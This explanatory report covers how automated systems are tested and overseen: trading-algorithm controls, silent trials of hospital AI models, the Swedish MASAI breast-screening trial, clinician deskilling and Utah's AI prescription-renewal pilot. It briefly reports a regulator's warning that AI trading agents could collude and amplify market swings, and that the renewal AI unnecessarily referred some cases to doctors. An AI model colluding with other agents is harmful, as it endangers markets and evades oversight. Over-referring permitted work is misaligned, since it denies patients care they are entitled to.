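The FCA's review of ten firms found that their automatic controls were stronger than their human oversight. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, and the firms generally released algorithms cautiously. But at some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded. In some cases, a few people had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. Firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulations. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading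 controls* (2025), the regulator required two of the ten firms to give formal assurances that they would improve.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), addresses several of the weaknesses seen at Knight and Citigroup. ESMA expects firms to add up all the child orders and compare the total with the parent order, which would have caught Power Peg. It recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. A Citigroup trader who had to re-enter the order's size would have had another chance to notice the wrong box. ESMA also warns that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader independently, so a firm cannot count it as the second team of monitors.

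The guidance followed an inquiry that ESMA began after Nordic share prices crashed in 2022. This was presumably the crash that coincided with Citigroup's order, which reached exchanges in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

AI is becoming more common in trading. AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) reports that 53 percent of the 323 institutions surveyed used AI or planned to within a year. The share reached 75 percent among large asset managers and firms trading with their own money. The trading firms also used AI to forecast prices and improve their strategies.

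ESMA describes an arrangement in which an AI model produces a trading signal and a conventional algorithm acts on it, often without a person in between. Preset limits suit this arrangement because a cap on the total position works even if nobody understands why the model produced a buy signal. The rules on reviewing changes are harder to apply. Knight released its new code on particular days, when someone could have checked it. A firm that keeps retraining a model may instead make many small adjustments, which ESMA warns can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

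Autonomous AI agents account for less of this activity, if traders are right. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while, though they have an obvious interest in that forecast. Regulators are already preparing for such agents. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that they could collude and amplify price swings.

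Agents at 20 firms could each stay below their own firm's limits while reacting to one another's sales and driving a price down together. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* raises the question of whether authorities need additional powers for cases in which interactions between models disrupt the market. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering one such measure. Disconnecting Knight would have removed one faulty trader from the market, but a switch that disconnected 20 firms at once would also remove many of the buyers who might have halted the fall.

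## Silent trials in hospitals: running a model without acting on it

A silent trial is a hospital's version of shadow mode. The hospital runs an AI model on the records or scans of its current patients, hides the predictions from the doctors and nurses treating those patients, and later compares the predictions with what happened.

Like paper trading, a silent trial can reveal late or missing data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, explains that it also tests whether delays or the number of alerts would make the model impractical. The log also has to include the time of each prediction, because a warning is useless if it comes after a doctor has started treatment.

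### A kidney model that failed in silence

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The patients, mostly infants, had hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine does not drain properly. Some cases clear up and others need surgery. Doctors usually scan these children every three to six months for several years and may add tests that involve radiation, needles and catheters. The team wanted a model to predict from the first ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery, so that other children could avoid some of the tests.

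The team trained the model on images of 1,643 kidneys and tested it on a random fifth of the collection. It measured accuracy mainly by the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery than to one that doesn't. The model's AUC was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinic staff treated the children as usual, while separate researchers ran the model on the images from each visit and later recorded which children had surgery. The AUC fell to 0.50 because the model classified all 523 kidneys as needing surgery.

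| Version of the model | Tested on | AUC | Surgical cases caught | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the old images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With the child's age and the side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Original, with new images saved as JPEG files | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
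| Retrained on old and new images, all as JPEG files | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The team first suspected that the patients had changed. Children in the silent trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The old images were JPEG files, which alter an image slightly to save space, and the new ones were PNG files, which keep every detail. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the accuracy. The original test could not have revealed the problem because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

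A model that flagged every child would probably have lost doctors' trust within days. A format problem that produced a few extra false alarms would have been much harder to notice in live use and could have led to unnecessary tests for children.

The final AUC of 0.92 also makes the model look more useful than it may be. The team had set the threshold to miss few surgical cases, so in the second silent trial the retrained model flagged about 380 of 711 kidneys. About 74 of those needed surgery, which means about four in five flags were wrong. Whether the model would spare children any tests depends on how doctors respond to its flags.

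### What silent trials usually measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026) covers work published from 2015 to 2025. The search found 891 articles, of which 75 met the review's criteria. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians at the hospital had established about the patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The articles also used different names for silent trials and gave different reasons for running them, which makes their results hard to compare.

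The articles included relatively little about the people who would use the model or how it would fit into their work. The Toronto team did more than most. It found that an untrained user could get a prediction in under a minute, and it surveyed 44 families, 68 percent of whom supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared that AI would replace contact with their doctor.

Hospitals have no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). In it, Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says some trials used measures with no clinical value.

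The review is part of Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, previously worked on silent trials at the Toronto hospital. The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) lists three aims: to find out how hospitals now run silent trials, to turn expert opinion into practical guidance, and to produce materials for patients, clinicians, developers and decision-makers.

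CANAIRI argues for local testing because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and records, so a model that works in one may fail in another. A silent trial lets a hospital test the model on its own data before staff depend on it. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that a hospital can use the trial to choose the threshold for alerts and to check whether the model is fair to its own patient groups. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial at the Toronto hospital an "algorithm graveyard".

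McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory. The Toronto results support that, but the hospital there had its own AI researchers, who had built the model and could repair it. A small hospital that buys a model may lack the staff to run a trial and the access to the model needed to fix any problems it finds. A mandate would help such hospitals more if it also required vendors to provide data and support.

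### The Epic sepsis model, first version

Many American hospitals adopted an AI warning system for sepsis without testing it themselves. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital have it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the warning system in 2018. It regularly scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

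Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the scores against 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports that patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33 percent), and its AUC was 0.63.

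Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the evaluation, traces the gap to Epic's definitions. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

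Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals do before deployment, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A hospital can move the alert threshold to catch more cases or to raise fewer false alarms, but this would not have improved the AUC, which already takes every possible threshold into account.

A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients supports Singh's explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the entire stay. The figure fell to 62 percent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected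 sepsis. Researchers running a silent trial can likewise overestimate a model if they count predictions that would have come too late to help.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It typically flagged the cases it caught between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians placed their first orders suggesting that they suspected sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

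False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. That threshold was a score of 14 at one system and 37 at another, which is a good reason to test the model locally.

These researchers collected their data after the new alerts had gone live. They counted a case as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompted those orders could be counted as a correct alert. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They write that silently testing both versions side by side would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial is therefore much easier to run before a tool goes live than afterwards.

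Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, did run the new version silently, without adjusting it to local patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays from this period in two ways.

They first gave each stay a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else it was the highest of the entire stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour, checking whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to a nurse's experience, since nurses receive alerts without knowing when a patient's sepsis will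 begin.

### What happens once people see the alerts

Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it fires, to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early alert, and the mute then blocked more timely ones. In real use, a nurse who saw the early alert might have watched that patient more closely, but the silent trial couldn't measure this effect because nurses didn't see the alerts.

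Silent trials can count alerts, but they cannot show whether a doctor will follow a wrong alert, ignore a correct one or stop looking for sepsis when none appears. Finding out requires a trial in which people see the predictions, and few makers of medical AI have run one. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorized in the United States.

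A silent trial can also easily miss alert overload, because it may show the usual number of alerts but end before the worst days. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the old Epic model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by about a third. A silent trial in 2019 could not have shown this increase. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

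A silent trial also doesn't show what happens when the tool goes down. If the server crashes during the trial, the log has a gap and patients get the same care as before. After two years of live use, staff may have come to wait for the alert, much as the doctors in the colonoscopy study found fewer growths without AI once they were used to it. During Michigan's pause, researchers could have measured how well staff recognized sepsis without the alerts, but they counted only alerts and patients. A hospital could learn more by switching a tool off for a planned period, with extra staff on hand, and measuring how quickly clinicians begin treatment. If it intends to employ fewer people once the tool works, it needs a trial that reduces staff, as some breast screening programmes have done by replacing one of two human readers with AI.

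### When a correct warning goes unused

Kwong and colleagues defend silent trials as a way to protect patients from untested predictions, but patients may also be harmed when nobody sees a correct prediction. In about 650 stays at Tufts, the model's score crossed the alert threshold before sepsis began, typically by two hours. Doctors may already have been worried about many of these patients, but treating some of the others two hours earlier might have made a difference.

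The main reply is that nobody knew at the time which warnings were correct. In Toronto, showing the first predictions to doctors would have meant telling every family that their child needed surgery. Staff must also pick out the correct warnings from many false ones. In the 2021 Epic study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. To find them, staff would have had to check 6,971 flagged stays, or 38 for each patient who might have benefited, taking time from other patients' care.

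This defence depends on uncertainty, so it weakens as good results accumulate. A hospital should decide in advance how long the trial will last and what results would end it early, as researchers often do in drug trials. Otherwise a model that has already proved accurate can stay hidden for months because nobody has scheduled a decision.

Letting researchers phone the ward whenever a score looks alarming is a poor compromise, because the trial would no longer be silent for those patients and their treatment would make it harder to compare predictions with outcomes. An exception makes more sense when a person can check the warning independently, which is much easier with a mark on a scan than with a sepsis score of 40. If a model marks a possible tumour, a radiologist can look at the same spot and decide whether to tell the patient's doctor.

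## Breast screening: replacing one of two human readers with AI

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which is called double reading. If the radiologists see something suspicious, they can recall the woman for more tests, after discussing difficult cases at a consensus meeting. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 women.

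The second reader therefore seldom changes the result, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. In 2021 and 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden tested whether AI could pick out the scans that most need a second reader. Their trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), is one of the few cases where an organization cut the number of people making a decision and properly measured the effect.

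### How the trial worked

MASAI ran within Sweden's ordinary screening programme. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, only 172 opted out. After each scan, the hospital's image system randomly assigned the woman either to standard double reading or to a procedure with AI:

1. A program called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. If the score was 10, two radiologists read the scan. If it was lower, one did.
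3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but first read the scan without further help. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then turned on marks showing where the AI had found something suspicious.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the scan to a consensus meeting. If a scan was in the riskiest 1 percent, the radiologist was supposed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

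A person read every scan, and only people could clear or recall a woman. The AI had live control only over whether a second radiologist read the scan, which a score of 10 triggered. It gave that score to about 7 percent of scans, so about 92 percent had one reader instead of two.

### What the researchers found

The first four rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The numbers in the last row come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

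| | With AI (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled who did not have cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. Nobody measured the time saved, but it would be about 970 hours at 50 scans an hour, a speed Lång and colleagues use for illustration.

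They also found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. Finding more cancers can harm patients, because some cancers would never have caused harm but treating them does. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue and might never have done so. But none of the increase was in low-grade in situ cancers, the in situ type most likely to be harmless.

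The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and some are there because a reader missed them. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20 percent more interval cancers with AI than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 percent fewer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

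The AI procedure therefore passed, though the unfavourable end of the confidence interval was close to the limit. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and the count was lower with AI (82 against 93), but chance could easily explain the difference. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, also describes the reduction as non-significant.

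Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in that group over the following two years. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval would mean only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, because many were small invasive tumours, but only longer follow-up can show how much.

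The researchers also changed two things at once, adding AI and removing a reader. No group had AI and two readers for every scan, so the trial cannot show whether removing the second reader led to missed cancers that AI with two readers would have found. For a programme short of radiologists, the main question is whether the new arrangement is at least as good as the old one. A programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably keep both readers and add the AI.

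### Why the researchers could safely remove a reader

Uber also removed one of two people, but across its whole fleet and without a comparison group. In MASAI, half the women still had two readers and no AI. A change in the population or a fault in the scanners would have affected both groups, so the researchers would have been less likely to attribute its effects to the AI.

Throughout the trial, the clinic also checked that the recall rate did not fall below the 2.1 percent average of the previous six months, since a drop could mean that readers were missing cancers. The researchers planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women. They could stop the trial if radiologists were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with the usual 5. The actual detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

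This safety limit was rather loose. It would have allowed a fall from 5 to 4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, or about 40 missed cancers among the 40,000 women in the AI group. The analysis also came after three quarters of the women in the trial had been screened. Until then, the main protection was the recall rate, which is indirect because readers can recall the usual number of women but choose the wrong ones.

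The trial was safer than these checks alone suggest because a missed cancer usually causes harm slowly and the scan stays on file. If the safety analysis had shown a problem, the clinic could have asked a second radiologist to read the scans that only one had seen, whereas Knight Capital could not undo its trades once they had gone through. The second reading could have caught many of the mistakes, though some women would still have been diagnosed months late.

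Harm that appears slowly also takes a long time to measure. The last woman joined the trial in December 2022, and the result on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A company that ran a six-week pilot would have learned only about workload and recalls.

The second reader was also easy to restore. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read. The software failed to process 342 scans in the AI group, or about four a week. The clinic gave these scans standard double reading, which the radiologists were still doing for half the women.

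### If the AI failed across a whole programme

MASAI did not test a complete AI outage in a programme that had already reduced its staff. If a programme had cut its radiologists' hours by 44 percent, returning to double reading would give those who remained almost 80 percent more work. Screening can usually wait a few days, so a short outage would mostly delay results. In a longer one, the programme could have one radiologist read each scan without AI. By the estimate that Lång and colleagues cite, this would miss about one more cancer per 2,300 women than double reading, which may be tolerable for a few weeks.

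A fault that left the software running would be more dangerous. If an update or a new X-ray machine caused the AI to give lower scores to scans with cancer, those scans would lose their second reader, and some would also lose the marks. This is plausible, since the kidney model in Toronto failed because of a change in file format.

Software updates change how the AI sorts scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newer of two versions gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older version, which MASAI used. Although the newer version did better, the trial's results do not automatically apply to it. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test later versions on them, and they write that any programme using AI needs a system to monitor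 the AI's performance.

### When the AI wrongly gives the all-clear

If the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, only the single reader is left to catch the mistake, and that reader is poorly placed to do so. In the safety analysis, radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 scans scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. Bainbridge's warning about watching a source where almost nothing happens applies here.

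The researchers showed radiologists the score on purpose, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms when it was low and, being more alert, to catch more cancers when it was high. But a score that was too low could also make a radiologist quicker to dismiss a real cancer. Reading the scan before turning on the marks does not prevent this, because the score is visible from the start.

An experiment suggests that the effect can be large. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers readers caught fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the wrong suggestion seems to have affected where they searched as well as what they concluded.

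A rough calculation, which applies only to cancers that the AI misses, shows why this matters more with one reader. If two readers each catch 71 percent of these cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss about 8 percent. A single misled reader who catches 39 percent will miss 61 percent. The real gap is smaller, because cancers that are hard for one reader to see are usually hard for another, and because the second reader in the Swedish clinic could see the first one's assessment.

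Wrong AI feedback had a smaller effect in another experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where it lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points across all participants. A tool that is usually right can therefore raise overall accuracy while making people less accurate on the cases it gets wrong.

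The MASAI results fit that pattern. Radiologists more than made up elsewhere for any cancers they missed because of misleadingly low AI scores. They also did not simply obey the AI, recalling only 39 percent of the women whose scans it ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, even though their instructions favoured recall for that group. But a false alarm is easier to catch than a wrong all-clear, because the AI marks a spot for the radiologist to examine only when it raises an alarm.

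Lång and colleagues warn that good results could themselves lead to over-reliance on AI over time. The increase in cancer detection grew from 20 percent at the safety analysis to 29 percent by the end of the trial, which may be an early sign of growing trust. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had become used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing it proved right. Chance could also explain the change. Greater trust helps while the AI stays accurate, but it becomes harmful if the AI gets worse without anyone noticing.

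### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

MASAI could not show how well radiologists would read without AI after years of using it. The trial lasted 20 months, and because of the randomisation, radiologists still did unaided double reading in about half their sessions. This probably kept them in practice, which a programme that uses AI for every scan would not do.

The best-known evidence on the loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. For a separate trial, the clinics' AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could compare procedures from the three months before its introduction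 with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system.

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate for adenomas (precancerous growths) fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

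However, the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the UK Science Media Centre that the extra work, rather than the AI, could be responsible (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The new patients may also have differed in ways not reflected in their age and sex.

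With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up for about half of the loss. Or heavier workloads and different patients may have lowered detection in every procedure, with the AI helping a little. The study cannot separate these explanations.

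Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that the passage of time did not distort their results, because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period. They suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, the problem is closer to complacency than to forgetting, and a clinic might be able to reverse it more quickly. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

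*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline over a much longer period than the Polish study covered. It followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 procedures, half of them without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in procedures without AI, while weaker ones showed no significant change. The study was not randomized.

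In a letter about the Japanese study, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with tiny growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it. In it, Okumura's team argue that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough that AI should have made little difference to whether a doctor saw them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed. Their explanation seems more likely, but a randomized trial would be needed to settle it. They also say that studies of skill loss differ too much to support firm conclusions.

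The Polish study is therefore a good reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose. In both studies, doctors still did many procedures without AI, so neither shows what happens when they stop doing so altogether. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skill.

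### Larger studies and wider use

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results, and the AI could send a scan to a consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. This adds a safeguard but saves no reading time, because both radiologists still read every scan. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) set out to estimate the savings from replacing one of the two radiologists in a Norwegian programme that invites about 680,000 women every two years. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers routine use in Germany.

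The European expert panel cites two non-randomized studies in which cancer detection rose by 17 and 18 percent with AI. In the first, radiologists' reading workload fell by 34 percent. These results make it less likely that MASAI's success was specific to one Swedish clinic, but they are weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the women or the equipment may have differed between the groups.

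Hernström and colleagues mention other randomized trials that were planned or starting. If cancer rates were the same as in MASAI, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers. A smaller trial could still show whether the procedure is safe with other software, other scanners and less experienced radiologists. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists all three among MASAI's limitations in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

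Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening without waiting for those trials, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told the university that getting started is "a rather low bar" because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. Keeping the trial's safeguards will take more effort. A region that uses AI for every scan has no control group, so it could mistake a gradual fall in detection for a change in the population.

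Such a region will also need new radiologists. MASAI allowed only those with more than two years' experience to read scans alone, and all but one of its 16 radiologists qualified. They had gained that experience under double reading, where beginners read many more scans and a colleague checks their results.

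## Prescription renewals in Utah: a contract that withdraws the reviewing doctor in phases

In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist still read every scan. Utah has agreed to go further in a prescription renewal pilot that began in January 2026. If the early results are good enough, an AI system will renew most of the prescriptions in the pilot without a doctor looking at them. Doctronic, which runs the system, offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called the pilot the first state-approved program in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

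Prescribing normally requires a licence, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", the state promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a doctor who is the named prescriber on a renewal without having dealt with the patient. Patients can still sue if a renewal harms them.

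Doctronic's evidence before the launch was about diagnosis rather than prescription renewals. Its own scientists had compared the AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video visits, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of them. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills first. A silent trial could have supplied some of that data.

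### How a patient gets a renewal

The contract lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and ibuprofen to treatments for diabetes, depression and high blood pressure. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. The AI may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests.

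A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks about eight things: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health (including any laboratory tests), allergies, and current symptoms.
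4. The AI either recommends renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. It is supposed to pass on cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or fall outside medical guidelines. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.
5. The renewal goes to a pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The pharmacist is therefore a human check in every phase of the pilot. But a pharmacist who sees a valid renewal for a familiar drug may have no reason to suspect that the patient's kidneys have got worse.

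### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews | Can the review stop a wrong renewal from going out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Yes |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | No |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals, monthly | No |

The contract counts the first 250 patients across all drugs, not separately for each class of drug. The list has nine classes, so a separate count would have required doctors to check renewals for 2,250 patients before the AI could act alone. With the single count, phase one could end with little more than one patient per drug.

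Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in phase two. The contract instead requires doctors to review every renewal for the 1,000 patients in that phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same terms as the contract.

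The contract is much less strict about what Doctronic has to achieve. It lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Utah did set them for Legion, a company running a similar pilot for renewing psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Because Doctronic's contract has no such numbers, the state and the company will already have seen the results when they decide what counts as passing.

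Phase two does not seem to have begun by the autumn of 2026. In July, Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one about seven months after the launch, so either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state was keeping the doctors in place longer than the contract required. On 12 October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the reduction in human oversight as a plan, though it is a short commentary and so only modest evidence of where the pilot stood.

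The contract ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months. Most of phases two and three would therefore have to take place during an extension.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed these cases. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals.

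The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that quotes the state's data sheet, says these patients got a video or phone appointment. Reviewers thought the AI was right to refer 69 percent of these cases and overcautious in the other 31 percent.

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. Phase one covers 250 patients, so the results probably come from fewer than 250 cases, although some patients renewed more than one drug.

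If there were 200 requests, the AI would have recommended 144 renewals. The first doctor would have approved 131 of them and the second doctor nine of the other 13, leaving four that neither would approve on the information available. With numbers this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first doctor's agreement with the AI runs from about 85 to 95 percent.

The 97 percent figure is also biased in the AI's favor because only disputed renewals got a second opinion. Nobody rechecked renewals that the first doctor wrongly approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer procedure would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor. By either figure, Doctronic would have fallen short of the threshold that Utah set for Legion.

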